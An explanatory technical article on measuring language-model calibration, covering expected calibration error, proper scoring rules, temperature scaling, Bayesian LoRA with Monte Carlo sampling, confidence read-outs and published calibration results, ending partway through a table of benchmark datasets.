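# Measuring the calibration of language models under distribution shift: expected calibration error, Monte Carlo samples and the limits of the metrics

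## What is calibration, and how is expected calibration error computed?

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and the share of those answers that are right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred separate days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Similarly, when a calibrated language model answers multiple-choice questions, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets 85% of its answers right but puts 99% confidence on each is poorly calibrated, even though it is more accurate than a calibrated model that gets 60% right and puts 60% confidence on each.

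Calibration matters when people act on a model's confidence. For example, a hospital might have a doctor review every automated diagnosis with confidence below 90%. The hospital can then infer the error rate of the unreviewed diagnoses from their confidence only if diagnoses with 90% confidence are correct about nine times in ten.

### Confidence, overconfidence and the reliability diagram

In this literature, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. On a four-option question, the model spreads a total probability of 1 over A, B, C and D, and its answer is the option with the highest probability. Confidence therefore cannot fall below 25% on a four-option question, or below 50% on a two-option one.

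Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, the probability that an answer given with confidence $p$ is right equals $p$. Calibration is a property of groups of answers drawn from some population of questions, so a single answer cannot be miscalibrated, even if it is wrong. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence falls below it. The same model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

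*Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wang (2023), also describes a stricter condition that covers the whole list of probabilities, not just the largest. Suppose a model gives 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% to the four options. Across all questions with exactly that list, the option at 20% must be correct a fifth of the time. Most ECE figures for language models cover only the top answer.

The reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. It groups answers by confidence and draws a bar for each group, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, the top of every bar lies on the diagonal. Bars that stop below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and bars that rise above it indicate underconfidence. (Wang's survey mistakenly reverses the two.) Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams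 for two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes. The bars for LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, roughly followed the diagonal, but the bars for a far more accurate 110-layer ResNet fell well below it.

The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bar is based on, so a bar based on three answers looks as reliable as one based on three thousand. A summary number can correct for this by weighting each bar by its number of answers.

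### The formula, worked by hand

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps in the reliability diagram. To compute it, divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and put each test answer into the bin that contains its confidence. For every bin $B_m$, work out the average confidence, conf($B_m$), and the share of right answers, acc($B_m$). Take the absolute difference, weight it by the fraction of all $n$ answers that fell into the bin, and add up:

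$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

For example, a model gives ten answers, five at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.6, and three answers in each group are right. With either ten or fifteen equal-width bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the other bins are empty.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
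|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Some papers report such a value as 0.15 and others as 15 or 15%, so comparing tables requires checking the scale first. In this example the model is perfectly calibrated at a confidence of 0.6 and badly overconfident at 0.9, but a reader can't tell from the ECE alone where the miscalibration occurs.

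Because ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, opposite errors cancel within a bin but not across bins. If all five answers at 0.6 had been right, that bin would be underconfident by 40 points and the ECE would rise to 35 points, even though average confidence over all ten answers (75%) would be close to overall accuracy (80%).

One variant of this formula, the maximum calibration error, keeps only the largest gap, which is 30 points here. Another squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives 21 points for the same ten answers. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared form in its experiments because it reacts more strongly to extremely miscalibrated predictions.

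All of these are estimates. The quantity behind ECE is the average gap over the whole population of questions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\,\bigr|$$

A finite test set doesn't directly give a model's calibration error over the whole population, because confidence varies continuously. Perhaps only one answer in the test has a confidence of exactly 0.8137, and one answer is not enough to estimate a success rate. Binning treats all answers with confidence between, say, 0.80 and 0.87 as if they shared one confidence, so their success rate can be estimated together. Roelofs and colleagues therefore use "true calibration error" for the population value and a subscripted ECE for the binned figure. They also prefer to read the first E in ECE as "Estimated", because the binned figure is not a proper expectation.

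The ten answers show why this separation matters. If a model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, its true calibration gap at that confidence is zero. But in a bin of five answers, getting either four or five right gives a measured gap of 10 points, and the measured gap can never be zero. About one time in twelve, such a model would get three or fewer of the five right. The 15 points in the example are therefore compatible with perfect calibration. In real test sets, the size of this effect depends on the number of questions and bins.

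### Where the measure came from

The idea of calibration is much older than modern neural networks. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) cites Murphy and Epstein (1967) and Dawid (1982) for the mathematical formulation. ECE comes from Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht at the University of Pittsburgh. They described it in a 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*, but later papers usually cite their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Both papers are mainly about methods for correcting the probabilities of an existing classifier. They use ECE as one of five measures for judging the corrections, along with accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, root mean square error and maximum calibration error.

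This original ECE applied to yes/no outcomes. One dataset in the 2014 preprint was used to predict whether patients with pneumonia would die or suffer serious complications. ECE grouped the predictions into bins by their probability of "yes", from 0 to 1, and compared the predicted probability in each bin with the actual fraction of "yes" cases. Predictions of a 5% risk counted as well calibrated if 5% of those patients died. Both papers used ten bins.

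Guo and colleagues adapted the measure to problems with many possible answers. They sorted predictions into 15 equal-width bins by the model's confidence in its top answer, then compared the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. Confidence in the top answer can't be lower than one divided by the number of options, so the lowest three bins are always empty on four-option questions, and the lowest seven on two-option ones. Later language-model papers adopted this form, and in 2022 Roelofs and colleagues described ECE with 15 equal-width bins as the most popular way to measure calibration error.

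In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured ECE across 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering both images and text, and found that it was typically between 4 and 10% before any correction. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.85% for LeNet, an older network, and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet. Calibration was worse in networks with more capacity and in those trained with less weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small during training. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors cause miscalibration, but they proposed a mechanism that involves the loss function.

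### Negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

Papers usually report ECE alongside other measures. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) names two common measures of how well a network expresses its uncertainty, ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL). The NLL of one question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The Brier score of one question is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the option's probability and the outcome (1 for the right option, 0 for every other). Both scores are then averaged over the questions, and lower is better.

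In the earlier question, the model gives 60% to A, 20% to B and 10% each to C and D. If A is right, the NLL is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and the Brier score is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.22. If B is right, the NLL is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and the Brier score is 0.6² + 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 1.02.

| Right option | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A (given 60%) | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| B (given 20%) | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| C or D (given 10%) | 2.30 | 1.22 |
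| Any option, had each received 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |

The last row gives a baseline for four-option questions. A model whose average NLL is above 1.39 would have scored better by spreading its probability evenly, however many answers it got right. NLL has no upper limit, and a question whose right answer received a probability of 0.1% has an NLL of 6.9. A handful of confident mistakes can therefore dominate an average NLL, but they have a bounded effect on an average Brier score, which in this form never exceeds 2.

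Conventions for the Brier score and NLL also vary. With four options, dividing the Brier score by the number of options turns 0.22 into 0.055. Guo et al. and Yang et al. both write NLL as a sum over the test questions, but the values Yang et al. report, mostly between 0.3 and 3.3, make sense only as averages per question.

Both scores belong to a family called proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the family through a forecaster whose honest belief is a probability distribution $Q$ and who may report any distribution $P$. If $S(P,Q)$ is the score she expects when she reports $P$ and outcomes follow $Q$, the rule is proper when

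$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper when only the honest report reaches the maximum. They treat the score as a reward, so higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature turns the sign round, so that lower is better, as it is with NLL and the Brier score here. The name seems to go back to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, and the idea at least to Good in 1952.

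Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 and announces $q$. Her expected Brier loss (counting only the rain term, which for two outcomes is half the total) is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7. Her expected NLL is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is also smallest at q = 0.7. If her reward were instead the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, she would expect 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is largest at q = 1, so she would do best to claim that rain is certain. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter on forecasting, presents the Brier rule as a repair of this scheme, because its quadratic penalty removes the incentive to push a forecast all the way to 0 or 1.

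*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* points out that a good proper score is not a measurement of calibration. Suppose it rains on half the days in a town. One forecaster says 50% every morning. Another says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.50 and 0.18. The second forecaster's predictions are more concentrated, which Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness. They describe the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. NLL and the Brier score mix calibration and sharpness. ECE is meant to isolate calibration, and is not a proper scoring rule.

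Guo and colleagues proposed that neural networks become overconfident because they are trained to lower NLL on their training examples. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those correctly, the only way left to lower the loss is to raise the probability of answers that are already right, so confidence moves towards 100% whether or not accuracy on new examples justifies it. In one CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse, so the network's classifications improved as its probabilities deteriorated. This is consistent with NLL being a proper scoring rule, because the true probabilities minimise its average over the population, whereas the network minimises it on a finite sample that it can nearly memorise.

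### Logits, softmax and temperature scaling

A network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each possible answer a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and in a multiple-choice test Yang and colleagues keep only those for the letters A to D, or for True and False. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

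$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 1.79, 0.69, 0 and 0 have exponentials of 6, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 10. Dividing each exponential by 10 gives probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, as in the example above. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Temperature scaling corrects a trained model's confidence by dividing all its logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. In the example, $T = 2$ softens the probabilities to 42%, 24%, 17% and 17%, while $T = 0.5$ sharpens them to 86%, 10%, 2% and 2%. As $T$ grows without limit, the probabilities approach equal shares, and as $T$ approaches 0, the top option's probability approaches 100%. The order of the options never changes, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. The chosen $T$ is the value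 that minimises NLL on held-out questions with known answers. Softening to $T = 2$ raises the NLL of the example from 0.51 to 0.87 if A is right and lowers it from 1.61 to 1.42 if B is, and the best temperature balances such increases and decreases over the whole held-out set. It is usually above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), which also calls temperature scaling arguably the most common way to calibrate.

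Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, to cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. On the image datasets it did better overall than corrections with many more parameters. The gains on text were smaller. ECE fell from 8.02% to 4.11% for a classifier of newsgroup articles, and did not fall on a set of Reuters stories, where it was already below 1%. Temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second to fit, so a more elaborate method has to improve calibration enough to justify its extra computation and complexity.

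### LoRA, the posterior and Monte Carlo samples

Much of the evidence on language models comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on a particular task, and specifically from low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. In the notation of Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, the layer then uses

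$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A,$$

where $r$ is the rank, the narrow dimension that $B$ and $A$ share, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. In the attention layers of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. With rank 8, the setting of Yang and colleagues, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536, which is 0.4% as many. Over all the layers they adapt, that comes to roughly 6 million trainable weights. Standard LoRA ends with one fixed value for each of them. In tables of results this baseline often goes by the label MAP (maximum a posteriori) or MLE (maximum likelihood estimation).

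Yang and colleagues concentrate on tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. With so little data, many different settings of the 6 million weights fit about equally well, so there is little reason to choose only one. The posterior is the probability distribution over all possible settings, given the training data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a setting $\theta$ is proportional to how well $\theta$ predicts the training answers multiplied by how plausible $\theta$ was before seeing them (the prior, here a bell curve around zero for each weight).

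$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

MAP is the single setting of the weights where this distribution peaks. The exact posterior can't be computed for millions of weights, so every practical method approximates it. Yang and colleagues train LoRA as usual, then fit a Gaussian distribution around the result. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would make the fit much worse, and wide where it would make little difference. This is a Laplace approximation, so the method is called Laplace-LoRA. Lin and colleagues instead learn the distribution during training. They make $A$ and $B$ random and generate each from a much smaller random matrix. Training takes about 1.2 times the resources of standard LoRA. As the randomness shrinks to zero, their method reduces to ordinary LoRA.

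To answer a question with a posterior, one averages over it. A Monte Carlo sample is one random draw $\theta_i$ of the weights from the approximate posterior, followed by one prediction with those weights. With $N$ draws, the model's final probability for answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \theta_i).$$

Suppose three draws of the weights give option A probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30. The average is 0.70, whereas it would have stayed near 0.95 if all three draws had given about that value. Averaging therefore lowers confidence where plausible settings of the weights disagree and preserves it where they agree, which is how Bayesian fine-tuning is meant to reduce overconfidence. Temperature scaling can't make this distinction because it applies the same $T$ to every question. Yang and colleagues approximate the network by a linear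 function of its weights near the trained values. This turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over logits, so they can draw the logits directly. Without such a shortcut, every draw requires another pass through the model, which is a reason to keep the number of draws $N$ small. The choice of $N$ also affects the scores.

### Distribution shift

The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a population of questions, so the same model can be calibrated on one population and overconfident on another. An ECE value therefore describes a model together with a set of questions.

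Distribution shift is a difference between the questions used to tune or calibrate a model and those used to test it. In a setup that later work on Bayesian LoRA has followed, Yang and colleagues fine-tune Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that call for common-sense reasoning. Testing on further OpenBookQA questions is the in-distribution case. For a small shift, they test on ARC, a similar set of multiple-choice questions. For a larger one, they use the computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The model still chooses among lettered options, but a question about contract law has little in common with the fine-tuning data.

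A correction fitted to data may not work under distribution shift. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on held-out OpenBookQA questions is the best one for OpenBookQA, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it suits questions about law.

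## Where does a language model's confidence figure come from?

An ECE value also depends on how the tester turns a model's output into a confidence. An image classifier gives one probability for each class, so the tester has little to choose. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words), not to whether its answer is true. Testers can derive a confidence from the output in at least four ways, here called read-outs, which can give very different confidences for the same answer.

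### Option letters and option texts

For multiple-choice questions, Yang and colleagues compute confidence by applying the softmax only to the next-token logits of the option letters, A to D. This requires only one pass through the model and leaves out any probability on other tokens. The omission matters little in their experiments, because they fine-tune the model to put its probability on the right letter, but an untuned model may put much of it on other tokens.

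Lin and colleagues describe a different read-out, which scores the text of each option. They append the option to the prompt after the word "Answer:" and average the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose option $j$ is $T_j$ tokens long, and $p_{j,t}$ is the probability that the model gives to its token number $t$ after reading the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. The option's score and its probability are then

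$$s_j = \frac{\ln p_{j,1} + \ln p_{j,2} + \dots + \ln p_{j,T_j}}{T_j}, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The option with the highest score is the model's answer, and its $\pi_j$ is the confidence. The quantity $e^{s_j}$ is the geometric mean of the option's token probabilities. Dividing by the token count $T_j$ keeps long options from scoring lower merely because their probabilities are products of more numbers below 1.

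Suppose the question is which of four objects conducts electricity best, and each option is two tokens long. After "Answer:", an untuned model puts half its probability on the four answer letters and nearly all the rest on the options' first words. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Confidence from letters | Probabilities of the two text tokens | Geometric mean | Confidence from texts |
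|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. copper wire | 0.45 | 90% | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| B. wooden spoon | 0.025 | 5% | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% |
| C. rubber band | 0.0125 | 2.5% | 0.02, 0.50 | 0.10 | 10% |
| D. glass rod | 0.0125 | 2.5% | 0.02, 0.50 | 0.10 | 10% |

The same model gives the same answer with 90% confidence by its normalised letter probabilities and 60% by its option texts. The raw probability of the letter A, 45%, is a third possible confidence figure. In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) base separate measures on the raw probability of the most likely token and on the normalised letter probabilities. If the model answered a hundred questions like this one and got 75 right, it would be 15 points overconfident by its letters and 15 points underconfident by its option texts. The ECE would be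 15 points in both cases, but the temperature that corrected one would make the other worse.

Much of the difference in the example comes from dividing by length. Without that step, the option texts would have probabilities of 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, and copper wire would get 86%. When all options have the same length $T$, dividing by it is the same as temperature scaling with temperature $T$. Longer options therefore give flatter probabilities. If two options are each twenty tokens long and one is twenty times as likely as the other, the confidence in the likelier one falls from 95% to 54%. Fine-tuning can widen the gaps between the scores again, so the effect on a tuned model is hard to predict.

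The difference between read-outs may already affect published comparisons. For standard LoRA, temperature scaling, Laplace-LoRA and other methods, the ECE values that Lin and colleagues report on six benchmarks match an earlier table by Yang and colleagues to the last digit. A new run would be unlikely to reproduce every digit. If the values come from the earlier paper, the table compares baselines measured on option letters with a new method measured on option texts, and the read-out could account for some of the gap.

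### Confidence stated in words or digits

Both of these read-outs need a short list of options and access to token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. A tester without them can ask the model how confident it is. The reply may be a phrase such as "fairly sure", which the tester has to convert into a number, but most tests ask for a number directly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

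A stated confidence is generated text and may not match the token probabilities. Unlike the confidence in the top option of a multiple-choice question, it has no minimum above zero, so a model can state 3%. Since there is no list of options to score, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and its maximum is 1.

The wording of the request can change the figure, and so can the point at which the model states it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, can state its confidence before the working or after the answer. The earlier figure estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while the later one estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, a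 calibrated figure before the working is 60% every time. After answering, the model could state 90% on six attempts and 15% on the four whose working looks weak, and still be calibrated. ECEs from the two positions therefore shouldn't be compared with each other.

*Humanity's Last Exam* reports root-mean-square calibration error rather than ECE. Code printed in *AssertBench* (2025) shows how this kind of calculation works. It sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into groups of 50 instead of bins of equal width, and takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each group. The result is never smaller than ECE computed on the same groups, and it is larger whenever the gaps differ in size.

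### Agreement among sampled answers

The fourth read-out is the share of repeated answers that agree with the one under test. The tester asks the same question $k$ more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and if $j$ of the new answers agree, the confidence is $j/k$. This method requires no probabilities or stated confidence from the model. With five further answers, the confidence can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so at most six of fifteen equal-width bins contain anything. The figure is also noisy. For a question on which 70% of all possible answers would agree, its standard deviation is about 20 percentage points with five further answers and just under 5 with a hundred.

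Agreement measures how repeatable an answer is, so a model with a firm misconception can give the same wrong answer a hundred times and get a confidence of 100%. Agreement still did well in a comparison by Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026). *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tested nine open reasoning models, with up to 14 billion weights, on two mathematics datasets, and six of those models on three question-answering datasets, giving 36 pairs of model and dataset. The table shows average ECE in percentage points, computed with 12 bins holding equal numbers of answers.

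| Read-out | All 36 pairs | Mathematics | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 19.7 | 10.2 | 29.3 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 29.6 | 14.7 | 44.5 |
| Stated confidence | 26.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 9.0 | 3.7 | 14.4 |

The highest average is more than three times the lowest, although the models and datasets are the same. The token figures are geometric means, as in the option-text method, but without a list of options to normalise over. The poor result for the final answer's tokens probably comes from the reasoning before them. If the working ends with "so the total is 42", the model will put nearly all its probability on 42 as the final answer, whether or not the working is correct.

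Stated confidence did badly even though Zollo and colleagues tried ten prompts for it and kept the one that worked best across a selection of models and datasets. The models were fairly small and had no special training in stating confidence, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones. Measuring agreement requires a hundred extra responses per question, which makes it impractical for most uses.

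### Sampling answers is not sampling weights

Papers use "sampling" to mean either drawing answers or drawing weights. When a tester samples answers, the weights stay fixed and tokens are drawn at random from the model's softmax distribution. The Bayesian methods draw the weights at random, so the softmax distribution itself changes from draw to draw. Moore and colleagues accordingly list agreement across repeated answers and variation across an ensemble as separate families of uncertainty measures.

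Suppose a model with fixed weights gives option A a probability of 95%. If we sample its answer a hundred times at temperature 1, we will get A about 95 times. This only gives a noisy estimate of a probability the softmax has already computed. More samples bring the estimate closer to 95%, even if far less confidence is warranted. Separate draws of the weights might give A very different probabilities, but sampling answers cannot reveal this disagreement because it uses only one setting of the weights.

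Sampling answers does add information when the model reasons before it answers. The probability of a final answer $a$ is then a sum over every possible piece of reasoning $r$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The share of sampled responses that end in $a$ estimates the total probability of all such responses, which no single pass through the model gives. With $k$ samples, this estimate is always a multiple of $1/k$. An average over $N$ draws of the weights is not restricted in this way, because each draw contributes a probability rather than a 0 or 1.

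A tester can use either kind of sampling without the other. In their mathematics experiments, Lin and colleagues set the decoding temperature to 0, so the model always takes the most likely token. The randomness comes from drawing the model's weights four times.

### Who decides that an open-ended answer is right?

A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters with an answer key. For open-ended answers, someone or something has to decide whether "0.5" matches "1/2", or whether a proof holds. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, the model states its confidence while it writes a proof, and the proof counts as correct if a verifier accepts it. The calibration error therefore measures the model's confidence against the verifier's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

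Measuring confidence by agreement between sampled answers also requires judging which answers are equivalent. Zollo and colleagues use exact matching for mathematics. For question answering, they count two answers as equivalent if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. A matcher that is too strict counts equivalent answers as different, which lowers the confidence. If it is also used for grading, it lowers the measured accuracy too.

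Grading errors shift the accuracy in every bin. If the true accuracy is $a$, the grader rejects a share $f$ of right answers and accepts a share $g$ of wrong ones, then the measured accuracy is

$$a(1 - f) + (1 - a)\,g.$$

If a model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers. But a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones will measure an accuracy of 73%, so the model will appear overconfident by 7 points. On a very hard test, the grader's errors can instead raise the measured accuracy. If the true accuracy is 10%, the same grader will measure 13.5%, which makes an overconfident model look less overconfident than it is.

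Faulty questions and answer keys can have much larger effects. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the items of Humanity's Last Exam. On the items that needed revision, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 19% to 49%, and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45. On the full set, accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and calibration error fell from 56 to 49. Much of the overconfidence first measured on the revised items came from errors in the test.

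### What counts as one prediction?

The predictions discussed so far were answers to questions, but in tests of text generation a prediction can be a single token. Lin and colleagues measure ECE this way on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each position, the model's confidence is the probability of its likeliest next token, and the prediction is right if that token comes next in the article. The ECE on the test articles is 1.48 points for standard LoRA and 1.41 for their method with two draws of the weights. On the 5% of tokens where standard LoRA is most uncertain, the ECE falls from 1.60 to 1.26.

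A low per-token ECE doesn't mean a model's confidence in its statements is well calibrated. Many tokens, such as the second half of a name, are easy to predict from the ones before. A prediction also counts as wrong if the model's most likely word is "big" and the text has "large".

It is less clear what counts as one prediction in the mathematics results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Lin and colleagues report a "CoT-ECE", where CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. For a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it falls from 12.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 5.81 with their method, while the accuracy of the final answers hardly changes (49.8% and 51.1%). They don't define whether a prediction is a final answer or each token of a solution several hundred tokens long. If it is each token, the figure would be weak evidence of whether the final answers are calibrated.

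Their results on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, allow a partial check of whether NLL is averaged over final answers or tokens. Standard LoRA and their method both solve 80%, or 24 problems, but their method lowers ECE from 11.26 to 5.26 and NLL from 0.298 to 0.114. Suppose each prediction is a final answer and the model gives its most probable one. On each of the six problems it gets wrong, the right answer then has a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total NLL. Even if the other 24 problems add nothing, the average is at least 6 × ln 2 / 30 ≈ 0.139. The reported 0.114 is lower, so under these assumptions it can't be an average over final answers. An average over tokens is more likely, and the ECE beside it may use the same unit. The NLL values for MATH are high enough to fit either reading.

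### Calibration figures for frontier models

Published calibration figures for the most capable commercial models mostly rest on the confidence that the models state. *Humanity's Last Exam* found that every model it tested was poorly calibrated and often gave wrong answers with high confidence. In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reported calibration errors above 70% for most models on the exam. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* reported an error of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions.

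This lower calibration error may reflect higher accuracy rather than more careful statements of confidence. If a model gave the same high confidence to every question, its calibration error would be that confidence minus its accuracy, so the error would fall whenever accuracy rose. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 93 and 97 on all four versions of the test, as one would expect if the model claimed about 95% confidence on almost every question. Zollo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the smaller models they tested, whose stated confidence was worst calibrated on the tasks that were hardest for them.

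The exam presents high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that a model can have either one without the other. A model that invents every answer and gives each a confidence of 0% has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right and always states 0% has an error of 100%.

More recent figures cover newer models but come from different questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to state their confidence from 0 to 100. In one test condition, the models gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them (72%) with a confidence of about 80 or more and only 15 with less than 50. These counts alone don't establish miscalibration, because a well-calibrated model that is usually right will also make most of its few mistakes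 at high confidence. The stronger evidence is that the models routinely stated 90 to 100% confidence and were right far less often than that.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated probability of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with the results. The average probability was 62%, and the model solved nine conjectures, or 10%. It was overconfident in every probability band, so its ECE over these bands is the difference, 51 points. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% each time. The probabilities were still informative about which conjectures were easier, as the model solved 5% of those it placed in the fifties and three of the eight it placed in the eighties.

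Researchers have long suspected that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, harms calibration. In 2023, Yang and colleagues cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report as finding that large models are reasonably well calibrated after pre-training but poorly calibrated after instruction tuning. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later studies cited by Zollo and colleagues found that post-training also tends to make reasoning models overconfident. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually rewards only the correct answer, so stating an accurate confidence earns no extra reward.

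Finlay and colleagues changed the reward to score two confidences, one that the model states before its working and another that it states after its answer. The first earns more the closer it is to the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second earns more the closer it is to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Both rewards use squared error, as the Brier score does, so accurate probabilities earn the most on average. Right answers earn a separate reward, because otherwise a model could do well by answering wrongly and stating a confidence near zero. On a mathematics test, their 7-billion-weight model had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that asks for only one confidence, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest.

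## What does the standard benchmark test show on familiar questions?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand questions usually makes a language model very overconfident, even on new questions from the same dataset. Bayesian methods remove most of this overconfidence, but so does temperature scaling. The differences between these corrections are much smaller than the improvement they all make. Most of the evidence comes from a test that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that essentially all later work on Bayesian LoRA has adopted this test.

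### The protocol and its datasets

The researcher fine-tunes a model on one of six question sets, then reports accuracy, ECE with 15 bins and NLL on other questions from the same set. Two of the six sets come from WinoGrande, which consists of sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one sentence, Ian volunteers to eat Dennis's tripe soup because one of them hates intestine, and the model has to choose between the two names. ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The counts in the table come from Samplawski and colleagues.

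| Dataset | Options | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-small | 2 | 640 | 1,267 |
| WinoGrande-medium | 2 | 2,558 | 1,267 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 1,119 | 1,172 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 2,251 | 2,376 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 4,957 | 500 |
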